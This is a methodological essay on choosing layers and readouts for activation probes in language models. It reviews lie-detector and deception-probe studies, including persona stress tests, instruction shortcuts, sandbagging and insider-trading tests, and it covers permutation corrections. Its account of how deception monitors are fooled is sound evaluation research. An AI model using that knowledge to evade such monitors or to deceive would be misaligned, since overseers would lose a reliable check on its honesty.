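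Averaging scores across layers helps most when the probes make different mistakes. Suppose probes on six layers each have an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, averaging raises the AUROC only to 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.86. But if three of the six layers carry no signal, averaging at that same correlation of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.71, worse than any one of the good layers alone.

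The loss rule would screen out such layers in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, which had about 153,000 training transcripts. It would be less reliable with few examples, because a lightly regularised probe could memorise the labels and reach a low training loss even at a useless layer. A study the size of Di Cicco's would therefore need a development split.

Deploying the averaged probe requires activations from all six layers, so a monitor can't stop at an early one. The extra computation is small, since six linear probes on 4,096-dimensional activations have 24,582 parameters in total. The bigger drawback is that the averaged score is harder to interpret, because it can't be attributed to any single layer.

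Readouts can be combined in a similar way. Liu and colleagues joined the mean-pooled vector to a second vector that weights early tokens positively and late tokens negatively, so it records how the activations change over a response. In identifying which of 100 models wrote a response, the mean alone reached an accuracy of 0.475, the second vector 0.383, and both together 0.476. In deciding whether one model derives from another, the second vector did better than the mean, scoring 0.749 against 0.541, and both together scored 0.749. The combination matched the better readout on both tasks but used twice as many weights.

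### Learning how to combine tokens and layers

A probe can also learn from the training data how much weight to give each token and layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, do this in two stages, first combining the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combining the layers' vectors into one for a linear classifier. They tested three ways of combining: simple pooling, learned weights, and self-attention, which lets the vectors interact before pooling.

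The learned weights come from

s_i = tanh(w · x_i),  a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j),  v = Σ a_i x_i

where x_i is the vector of token or layer i, w is a learned vector, a_i is the resulting weight and v is the combined vector.

The table shows results on Llama-3.2-3B. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

| Way of combining | Trained parameters | F1, ToxicChat | F1, WildGuardMix | Accuracy, six emotions or similar labels | Time per prompt |
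|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | About 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 29.7 ms |
| Learned weights | About 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 30.9 ms |
| Self-attention | About 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 40.3 ms |

The accuracy column shows results on Emotion, a dataset of short texts, each labelled with one of several emotions. On film reviews, where simple pooling already reached 94%, the learned methods added only about one point.

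The model alone takes 26.4 ms per prompt to generate a single token, so learned weights add 17% to that time and self-attention adds 52%. The probe runs only once per prompt, so these percentages are smaller for longer answers.

The simple pooling in the table mixes all the layers, good and bad, so these gains don't show that a learned combination beats a well-chosen layer. SentriLlama, an earlier method that selects one layer and trains a classifier on it, is a closer comparison. On the same base model, it scored 95.8% on film reviews and 95.9% on short review snippets, slightly above self-attention's 95.2% and 95.4%. On Emotion it scored 82.2%, below self-attention's 87.7%. The SentriLlama figures come from other researchers' experiments, so small differences mean little, but the gap on Emotion is large enough to suggest that combining layers helps on some tasks.

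The formula for the learned weights also limits what we can infer from them about layers. The tanh keeps every s_i between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. With 28 layers and the initial token vectors, one layer can get at most about 21% of the total weight. Meyoyan and Del Corro observe that no single layer dominates and take this as a sign that safety information is spread across the network. That may be true, but this probe could not have put most of its weight on one layer even if all the information were there.

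Learned combinations still need a development split. Meyoyan and Del Corro compared about 100 configurations per dataset on validation data, varying the learning rate, the number of attention heads and the type of pooling, among other settings. Learned combinations also need more training data than a linear probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro's smallest dataset had 7,000 examples, and they say the minimum is unclear, particularly for self-attention. With a few hundred labelled examples, a linear probe at a layer chosen by nested cross-validation is the safer option.

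## What if the development data do not resemble the test data?

Choosing a layer and readout on a development split keeps the selection from inflating the test score, but the split can still rank the configurations badly. Researchers often train deception probes on simple contrasts, such as a model's answers when told to be honest and when told to lie, and then test them on more realistic behaviour. A development split taken from the training data contains the same contrast. If the instruction reveals the label, a probe on a layer that encodes only the instruction will score well on that split.

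Suppose the instruction and the truth agree in every development example. A probe at layer 5 that detects only the instruction gets 99% of these examples right, while a probe at layer 30 that detects whether the answer is false gets 90% right, so layer 5 scores higher. On test data where every answer follows the same instruction, the layer-5 probe cannot tell true answers from false ones, while the layer-30 probe still gets 90% right. A larger development split of the same kind would only make the builder more confident in the wrong layer. Including counterexamples would help, because if the instruction and the truth conflict in a share q of the development examples, the layer-5 probe scores 0.99 − 0.98q, which falls below 0.90 once q exceeds about 9%.

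### Two lie detectors at layers 4 and 5

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lie detectors still flag falsehoods when a language model plays a character who believes them. Their 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions, three models answered once as the ordinary assistant and once as the character. The researchers kept only questions where the assistant was right and the character was wrong.

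They scored the probes on these answers in two ways. In the on-policy test, each answer comes after the system prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. In the shared-persona test, both answers come after the character's prompt, so the prompt doesn't help predict the label.

In three more tests, truth conflicts with another property. The false answer is the one the model assigns a higher probability, the one that matches a character's private belief, or the one that follows a formatting instruction. In the formatting test, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares the true answer "(13)" with the false answer "[11]".

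The study compared ten linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Eight probes came from earlier work, one was an adaptation of one of those, and one was new. For each probe, the researchers held out part of its own training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on that held-out part. This gave layers between 18 and 34 for eight of the ten probes, but layers 4 and 5 for the other two.

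Both exceptions replicate designs by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Like the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the instruction probe is trained to distinguish honest from dishonest instructions. The self-description probe uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and its direction is the difference between the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No".

Von Klinski and colleagues don't explain why the rule picked such early layers. A likely reason is that differences this simple are easy to read after a few layers, so AUROC reaches its maximum and the rule stops there. The fitting method also affects which layer the rule picks. The same rule chose layer 34 for another of the ten probes, which uses nearly the same data as the instruction probe but finds its direction with principal component analysis instead of logistic regression.

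For the two exceptions, the researchers instead chose the layer that scored highest on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. This gave layer 22 for the instruction probe and layer 36 for the self-description probe. They published the AUROCs at both depths.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
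|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Shared persona | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Formatting | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The later layer scored higher in only five of the ten comparisons. On the on-policy test, it helped the instruction probe a lot but made the self-description probe much worse. Scores moved away from chance (0.5) more consistently. Their average distance from it rose from 0.05 to 0.22 for the instruction probe and from 0.07 to 0.31 for the self-description probe.

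At the later layers, both probes respond strongly to something other than truth. The instruction probe's 0.170 on the formatting test means that it usually ranks an obedient false answer as more honest than a disobedient true one. Reversing the sign of the self-description probe at layer 36 would raise its 0.196 to 0.804 but lower its 0.956 to 0.044.

### Was the exception fair?

Von Klinski and colleagues say that the exception favors the two probes and matches how the original designers chose their layers. Keeping layers 4 and 5 would have invited the objection that the new probe had only beaten probes with poorly chosen layers. The role-play dataset is not one of the five tests, so the exception didn't involve choosing layers by their test scores.

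But the layers of the other eight probes weren't chosen using role-play data. Those data are probably closer to the persona tests than most of the training sets, so some of those probes might have improved too. The decision was also made partly because layers 4 and 5 looked too early. A less careful researcher could keep making such exceptions until the comparison gave the result they wanted. It would have been fairer to choose every probe's layer by both methods and report both sets of scores.

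The study's main conclusion holds whichever layer is chosen, since both probes fail at least one test at either layer. The explanation for the failure is less certain, because the instruction probe appears to track obedience at layer 22, but its score of 0.520 on the formatting test at layer 4 is not evidence of this.

A better layer also can't fix a probe that has learned the wrong thing. The new probe and one of its competitors both use layer 20 and learn from true and false statements about simple facts. The new probe's training data also include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. On the shared-persona test, the new probe's AUROC was 0.976 and the competitor's was 0.885. On the formatting test, the scores were 1.000 and 0.105. The formatting result is unsurprising because the added questions target the shortcut which that test checks, but the shared-persona result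 is evidence that the training data made the difference.

A mismatch can cause a much larger error than the optimism from a layer sweep. Suppose a builder used the on-policy answers to choose among the ten probes. On Gemma 3 27B, the chosen probe has an AUROC of 0.982 on those answers but 0.201 on the shared-persona test, where the best probe scores 0.934. On Gemma 4 31B, the chosen probe's AUROC falls from 1.000 to 0.171, while the best probe scores 0.988. Both chosen probes rank most test pairs in the wrong order, even though the builder didn't use the test data to choose them.

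### Excluding the early layers

Another safeguard is to rule out early layers for every probe. Kumar (2026) did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* with four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with a prompt asking for a false answer. Kumar trained a probe at every layer on the last token of the answer.

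In all four models, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers. Probes that early might just be detecting the system prompt, so Kumar excluded the first 30% of the layers when choosing the best one. Kumar then chose layers 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000.

The paper describes a 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test data but doesn't state which part was used to rank the layers. This omission hardly affects the reported AUROCs, because every layer beyond 30% depth scored above 0.996, but it matters for any claim about where deception is represented. When Kumar resampled the data and allowed all layers, the 95% interval for the best layer in the 27B model ran from layer 9 to layer 61. In the 4B model, the median best layer was 6, which the depth limit excludes.

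The limit doesn't remove the confound, because attention can also carry information about the system prompt into later layers. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The 4B probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these failed lies and 0.998 on the successful ones. The 27B probe had AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000, respectively. Kumar notes that the probes may detect an intention to deceive, but probes that only detected the prompt would produce the same result.

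These nearly perfect scores also didn't carry over to other kinds of deception. On role-play scenarios, the same probes scored between 0.443 and 0.572. To test whether the wrong layer caused the drop, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that worked best for the target data. Mean AUROC over all pairs of datasets fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27B model, so Kumar concluded that the layer was not the cause.

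The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The paper's table of transfer scores gives averages of 0.575 and 0.418 at the original layers, not 0.711 and 0.602, and Kumar doesn't explain the difference. Measured against those lower averages, changing the layer would have raised the scores by 0.09 and 0.16. The retrained probes still score 0.34 and 0.43 lower than probes trained on the target data, so the layer can't be the whole problem. Kumar also used the layer where a target-trained probe does best, which may not be the layer where a probe trained on other data transfers best.

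Another of Kumar's results suggests that layers with equal development scores can perform very differently on other data. When the 27B model answered in styles such as pirate talk or slang, the probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34 trained on the same unstyled data averaged about 0.92. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but the 4B model's average also rose, from 0.759 to about 0.91, with no reported change of layer, so something else probably differed between the experiments.

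*Layer by layer, module by module* found that the best component of an image model to probe depends on how far the images are from the model's pretraining data. This is only suggestive here, because the mismatch is with the model's pretraining data rather than between the probe's training and test data.

### Where development data can come from

Machine-learning researchers have faced the same problem in domain generalization, where a classifier learns from several sources of data, called domains, and has to work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because every way of choosing assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. They compared three:

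- Hold out part of each training domain. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Hold out each training domain in turn, and keep the settings that do best on average on the missing one. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from the same wider collection.
- Use labelled examples from the test domain. They call this an oracle and say that it is not a valid way to benchmark methods, since the test domain is supposed to be unseen.

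They tried 14 training methods on seven image benchmarks, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data.

| Data used to choose the settings | Average of seven benchmarks | Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of each training domain | 66.6% | 51.5% | 46.1% |
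| Each training domain in turn | 63.2% | 36.7% | 41.4% |
| Labelled examples from the test domain | 68.7% | 57.8% | 53.0% |

Choosing with labels from the test domain raised the average by only about two points over choosing with held-out training data, and nearly all of the gain came from two benchmarks. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label, but the relationship changes between domains. In Terra Incognita, a set of animal photographs, the background can act as a shortcut. On the other five benchmarks, the two ways of choosing differed by at most 1.2 points. This fits the probe results, where the source of the development data matters most when the training data contain a shortcut.

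The choice of development data can also change how methods compare. Invariant risk minimization, which is designed to ignore unstable shortcuts, beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST by 0.5 points when tuning used held-out training data and by 9.9 points when it used test-domain labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore warn against comparing a method tuned on the test domain with one that wasn't, and ask researchers to label such results clearly.

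Their oracle differs from picking a test-set winner because they chose settings on 20% of the test domain's data and measured accuracy on the other 80%, so luck in the selection examples didn't inflate the score. But using test-domain data to choose settings changes what the score can support. The options for a probe are as follows.

| Development data | What a score on separate test data supports |
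|---|---|
| Held-out training data | How well the probe works in a situation that had no influence on the choice |
| A third dataset | The same, if the builder picked that dataset without looking at test results |
| Labelled examples from the target | How well the probe works on that target when such labels are available |

Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer on held-out training data, so, as they point out, the choice can't bias their results on the evaluation sets. The layer can still be a poor choice, though, and their deception probes did far worse on outside data than in cross-validation.

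A third dataset is most useful when the shortcut in the training data fails on it. For a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the third dataset could contain true and false answers given after the same instruction. A deception dataset chosen at random may contain the same shortcut and so favour the same bad layers. Even with a good third dataset, one test set is evidence about only one new situation, so anyone claiming that a probe works in new situations generally needs several test sets that differ from one another.

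### How much a few target labels help

Labels from the target can help a lot if the builder also trains on them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on examples from each target reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Using those labels only to choose a layer would probably help less, because the probe's direction would still come from the other data.

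A choice based on only a few labels is also noisy. With 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a smaller set of test-domain examples and found the variance "unacceptably high". *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that an unusually easy or hard subset can make performance look better or worse than it is.

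Later researchers disagree about whether using target labels is acceptable. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that it is, because training-like data can lead to the wrong choice of model when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and labelling a few target examples is often feasible. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) avoids target labels because they leak information about the test data, but concedes that training-like data may not be the best basis for choosing a model either. Each position is reasonable for a different purpose. A company monitoring one known application can label some of its own conversations and should use them, but a researcher claiming that a probe detects deception in unfamiliar situations can't use labels from those situations to build it.

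Builders without target labels can try to imitate the change they expect. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its image classifiers on the test data, following earlier papers, but also checked them on a validation set made by altering training images. A similar validation set for probes could contain answers in several styles. Kumar added four styles to the training data, and the resulting probes averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on four other styles. Holding out some styles for development would let a builder choose the layer whose probe works best on unfamiliar styles, though it would not detect shortcuts that every style shares.

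In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose scoring each candidate model on both its validation error and how much its internal representations differ between domains. A probe builder could similarly penalise layers where activations differ greatly between datasets. But a layer's activations can be similar across datasets because they carry little information, so this penalty works only alongside a measure of accuracy.

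When target labels are available, a study can choose one layer without them and another with them, then report both test scores. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, mainly uses held-out training data for selection and adds an oracle, which selects using the target labels. For a probe, a small difference between the two scores would suggest that better development data would not have helped much, and that any remaining weakness lies in the training data or the probe itself.

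## Which conclusions fail when the layer was chosen on test data?

If a builder chose the layer by its test score, that score is too high, but the conclusion may still be right. A claim that probes can decode a property at all usually holds if the effect is large, and the builder can check it without collecting new data. A claim about the depth at which the property appears is more fragile, because tiny differences in score can decide which layer is chosen. A comparison between methods or models can fail when one side had more configurations to choose from.

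### That the property can be decoded at all

Suppose the best of 96 probes gets 116 of 200 test texts right, and half of the texts are true. Someone guessing at random would do this well only 1.4% of the time, so the result would be significant if that probe were the only one tested. But among 96 independent guessers, at least one would do this well about three times in four. The chance is lower for real probes because their answers are correlated, but the builder doesn't know in advance how much lower.

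A permutation test of the maximum takes account of both the search and the correlation:

1. Run the whole search on the real labels and record the best test score.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle for every layer and readout.
3. Refit every probe on the shuffled labels, score them all, and record only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 199.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

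If three of 199 shuffled searches match or beat the real one, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. Shuffling breaks the link between texts and labels, so the shuffled searches show how high the best score can get by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the same calculation for similarity scores between models and traces it to Westfall and Young (1993).

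Testing each layer separately is far too lenient. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured this on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins bound to other molecules. Their probes predict which parts of a protein line its binding pocket. They shuffled the labels 100 times, refitted the probes at all 48 layers each time, and set a 5% threshold for each layer. In about 70% of shuffles, at least one layer passed its threshold. With 48 independent layers the figure would be 91%, and about two dozen independent layers would give the observed rate.

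The shuffle has to be the same at every layer because neighbouring layers tend to get the same texts right by chance. Separate shuffles would remove that correlation and make the best shuffled score too high, so the test would be too strict. Labels also have to be shuffled within groups in the data. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled labels only within each protein, so every protein kept its number of positive labels. If a probe dataset contains one true and one false answer to each question, the equivalent is to swap the two labels at random within each question.

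Every choice that the builder made by looking at scores belongs inside the loop. With 480 configurations, 199 shuffles mean about 95,000 extra fits. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids most of this cost with ridge regression, a linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. After 6.5 seconds to build the matrix for two sets of 1,000 texts, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours of refitting. (The matrix depends on the regularisation strength, so a search over strengths needs one matrix for each.)

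Another approach is to compute a p-value for each layer and correct for the number of tests, but this can fail when the data contain few independent groups. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) shuffles labels between whole tasks, so only a limited number of distinct shuffles are possible. Of its 96 combinations of layer and activation type, at least 16 must reach the smallest possible p-value before any can be significant after correction. These counts imply that the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. A test of the maximum could reach significance with a single strong result, and the study uses the maximum for another of its measures.

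The shuffled maxima can also show which layers are above chance. *GLOW* (2026), a method for finding effects in regions of brain images, accepts a region if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima. A probe builder can apply the same rule to layers. If the property is absent from every layer, the chance of making any false claim is then about 5%. The scores should be about equally noisy, though, or the noisiest readout will set the threshold for all the others.

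A significant result means that the best score from the search is higher than luck would explain. That score is still inflated, and the probe may be picking up something in the prompt other than the intended property.

### That it sits at a certain depth

Suppose two neighbouring layers each classify about 75% of 200 texts correctly, and on eight of those texts only one of the two is correct. Those eight texts determine which layer scores higher. If they split five to three, the accuracies differ by 0.01. Two equally good layers would show a gap at least that large nearly three times in four.

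A confidence interval helps in comparing two layers only if it is for the difference in their accuracy, computed on the same texts. In this example, the 95% interval for either layer's accuracy is about ±0.06, but the interval for the difference is only about ±0.03, because the layers agree on the other 192 texts. Two layers can therefore have overlapping intervals even when one is reliably better.

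Resampling the texts and repeating the selection shows how stable the winning layer is. In Di Cicco's study of code correctness, the layer that won most often did so in only 16 of 50 splits, which supports at most a claim about a range of layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports such a range for each of its five probe targets in Qwen3-1.7B. For one target, whether the model answers questions about obscure subjects correctly, the range within one standard deviation covers nearly the whole network, so the paper warns against reading that peak as a claim about depth.

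Reporting the first layer where a signal appears, instead of the peak, creates a similar problem. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated a weak signal that starts at layer 20 of 65 and looked for the first three consecutive layers above the chance threshold. With independent noise at each layer, this rule put the start at layer 22. When the noise in neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9, it put the start at layer 1, because the noise happened to push three consecutive layers above the threshold together. Requiring five consecutive layers gave the correct answer.

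The resampling interval ran from layer 0 to layer 22 under both rules, so it gave reason to doubt the wrong estimate but no evidence that the other was right. On the shuffled protein labels, the three-layer rule found a signal 12% to 17% of the time and the five-layer rule 4% to 7%. These rates support the longer run better than the simulation does, because they come from a real model's activations. The right length depends on how strongly a model's layers are correlated, so five is not right for every model.

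With the real labels, all 48 layers passed their thresholds in each of four groups of proteins. The starting layer was therefore the first layer for every group, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reported that their planned comparison of depths was uninformative. They also warned that a weaker signal crosses a fixed threshold at a later layer even if it starts at the same one, so a difference in strength can look like a difference in depth.

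A peak in the middle of a network can also come from ordinary differences in wording. Braun tries to measure and remove that effect in a protocol for detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training. The protocol tests whether probes can separate suspect items from reference items that the model hasn't seen. It combines the accuracies at all layers instead of selecting one layer. The weights add up to zero, with negative weights for early layers and positive weights for late ones, so a constant advantage at every layer cancels out.

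It then repeats the calculation on a placebo, two halves of the reference set that differ in some surface feature of the text. The model saw neither half in training, so the placebo profile shows how a difference in wording alone looks at each depth. The final statistic is

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

where w_ℓ is the weight for layer ℓ, A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy on suspect and reference items, and P_ℓ is its accuracy on the placebo. Suppose three layers have weights −1, 0 and 1, accuracies 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and placebo accuracies 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68. The accuracies rise by 0.10, but the placebo rises by 0.08, which leaves T = 0.02. Braun compares T with its values under shuffled labels.

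In simulations where differences in wording became 50% easier to read with depth, the version without a placebo reported contamination in 72% of clean datasets, and the version with one in 5%. The correction is also needed for real models. On a dataset whose suspect and reference texts come from different periods, the placebo profiles of two Pythia models peaked in the middle of the network. The gap between a profile's highest and lowest points was 13 percentage points for one model and 29 for the other. A researcher could easily have mistaken such a peak for the depth at which the models store memorised text.

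The protocol failed on a different test, in which Braun applied it to a model whose developers had deliberately added a random part of a benchmark to its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Shuffling the labels shows how much T varies by chance when the placebo stays fixed, but the placebo also depends on a random split. Braun drew eight splits for each case, and the placebo term varied more than the shuffled values of T did.

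| Copies in training | Text that the probe reads | T | p, placebo fixed | Placebo variation ÷ shuffle variation | p, with placebo variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The one significant result is no longer significant once the test includes the variation in the placebo. The placebo's spread is 1.31 times the original spread, so the combined spread is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65 times the original, and a result 2.4 standard deviations from zero is only about 1.5 away. The result was already suspicious because it came from the model with fewer copies, and the question-only probe on the same items had the opposite sign. Braun draws no conclusion about this case.

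The simulations did not show the problem because their placebo split used a close correlate of the variable that made the texts differ. With real text, the researcher has to guess which feature matters, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. A placebo profile is still useful for judging a claim about depth, but the researcher has to compute it from several splits and include the variation between them in the uncertainty.

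### That one method beats another

When researchers report each method's best test score, a method with more settings has more chances to score high by luck. In the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 0.75 and 200 test texts, the best of 96 equally good configurations beats the best of two by an average of 0.019 if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.042 if the correlation is 0.5. A new probe tuned across every layer and readout could appear to beat a baseline tried in only two configurations, even if the two methods are equally good.

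*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison that avoids this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. An SAE probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differ most between the two classes. The comparison tests whether SAE probes help someone who already has ordinary probes.

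They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and probed the last token in Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, the same after compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, with ten settings for each. For each dataset, the comparison works as follows:

1. Tune every method on validation data.
2. Among the ordinary methods, take the one with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
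3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, choose again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

They call this the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. Suppose the best ordinary probe has a validation AUROC of 0.90 and a test AUROC of 0.88, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe lowers the test score by 0.01, because its higher validation score gets it selected. If the researchers had compared the best test scores instead, adding a probe could never have lowered the score, so even a useless method would show a small average gain.

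With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The change is zero on the other 99 datasets, so a modest benefit on a few tasks could be hard to see in the average. A gain of 0.02 on all 14 datasets would raise the average by only about 0.0025. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful average gain with scarce training data or unbalanced classes, where validation chose them on up to 40 datasets.

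The method assumes that validation data resemble test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe chosen beforehand in experiments with wrong training labels or test texts that differed from the training texts. Logistic regression did better on average.

Another experiment shows how a restricted baseline can make a new method look good. The SAE probes could take each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the ordinary probes could at first use only the last token.

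| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Datasets where an SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared when the ordinary probes could use all the tokens too. The percentages match only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the sample as 60.

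Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores to decide which SAEs and how many features to include, so the comparison wasn't completely free of test data. They disclose this, and because it favours SAE probes, it makes the negative result more convincing. But choosing among several SAE probes using noisy validation data also creates more chances to pick a bad one. They point out that SAE probes also had lower average test scores in direct comparisons, so the selection rule doesn't explain the result.

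A stronger objection is that using one layer for every task could hurt SAE probes more than ordinary probes. The main experiments use layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. A model might represent a concept with a few SAE features at layer 12 and with hundreds at layer 20. An ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals at layer 20, but an SAE probe limited to 16 features can't. The repeat on Llama 3.1 8B doesn't answer this objection, because it also used only the layer where ordinary probes did best.

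A fairer comparison would include every method at the same layers and use validation data to choose both the method and the layer. This would probably help SAE probes on some tasks, but ordinary probes would also gain from the extra layers, so it isn't clear that the overall result would change. Choosing among more options would also be noisier on datasets with few validation examples.

### That larger models encode more

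Larger models usually have more layers, so a researcher who reports each model's best layer gives the larger models more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues found this problem in comparisons between vision models and language models. Earlier researchers had measured how similarly two models arrange the same items, taken the highest score over all pairs of layers, and found that this score rose as the language models became more capable.

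Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models and found that the highest similarity score between layers rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair of layers separately didn't remove the rise, but correcting the maximum did. They then corrected the maximum for 204 real pairs of vision and language models. For one common similarity measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on which items are close neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, so part of the original finding held.

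The fall to 0.45 comes from correcting for both depth and width, because wider models have longer vectors, which also raise that similarity measure by chance. Width doesn't affect a probe tested on separate data in the same way, because a probe that has learned nothing averages an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of vector length.

The depth problem also applies to probes, but it's usually smaller because the search covers single layers instead of pairs. Suppose probes on every layer of a 12-layer model and an 80-layer model have a true accuracy of 0.75, and the test split has 200 texts. If the noise is independent across layers, the best scores would average about 0.800 and 0.824, so the deeper model would appear better by 0.024. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the difference would be only 0.008. Choosing the layer on a small test split could therefore produce a trend of 0.02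 across model sizes by itself, but not a trend of 0.10.

Choosing each model's layer on development data removes the part of the difference between models that is due to luck. But if layers differ in quality, the best of 80 layers will still tend to be better than the best of 12. Giving every model the same number of candidate layers, as Acharya and colleagues did, limits this advantage.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead uses the correction by Gröger and colleagues. It takes c, the score that the shuffled maxima rarely exceed, and reports (T − c)/(1 − c), where T is the observed maximum, or zero if T is below c. For a probe with a best AUROC of 0.72 and a c of 0.60, this gives 0.30. Shuffled labels show how much luck can add to scores near chance. Luck may add a different amount to the score of a probe that works well, so a development split is better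 when the data allow one.

### When the choice of layer hardly matters

When an effect is large and appears across many layers, the conclusion can hold even if the layer was chosen carelessly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to recognise prompts that derail its responses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Someone who had picked the worst layer in that range would have reported about 0.83 instead of the peak of 0.866 and reached the same conclusion.

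At every layer from 16 onwards, the probe also beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Fixing any one of those layers in advance would have given the same p-value, so the finding doesn't depend on the search. Similarly, the protein study's claim that its probes can decode binding pockets doesn't depend on which layer was chosen, since all 48 passed.

A plateau of similar scores across layers protects a claim about decodability from the effects of choosing the layer on test data, but it weakens any claim about location. If 40 layers score within 0.04 of one another, the data can't single out the top one. A plateau also doesn't rule out other explanations for the score. A model with one billion parameters never produced the derailed responses, yet probes on it still reached 0.72, because the prompts that cause those responses tend to be more ambiguous. The larger model's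 14-point lead over this control is therefore more relevant evidence than its lead over chance.

Forty layers with high scores are also not forty separate confirmations, because all of them use the same texts.

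## Can a result chosen on test data be repaired?

If researchers report the best of 96 test scores and kept no development split, they can still correct the result, most reliably by testing the winning probe on new texts. Otherwise, they can choose again using half of the old test set and score the winner on the other half, or rerun the study with nested cross-validation. They can also estimate the overstatement and subtract it, though this option depends most on assumptions.

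### New texts, or half of the old ones

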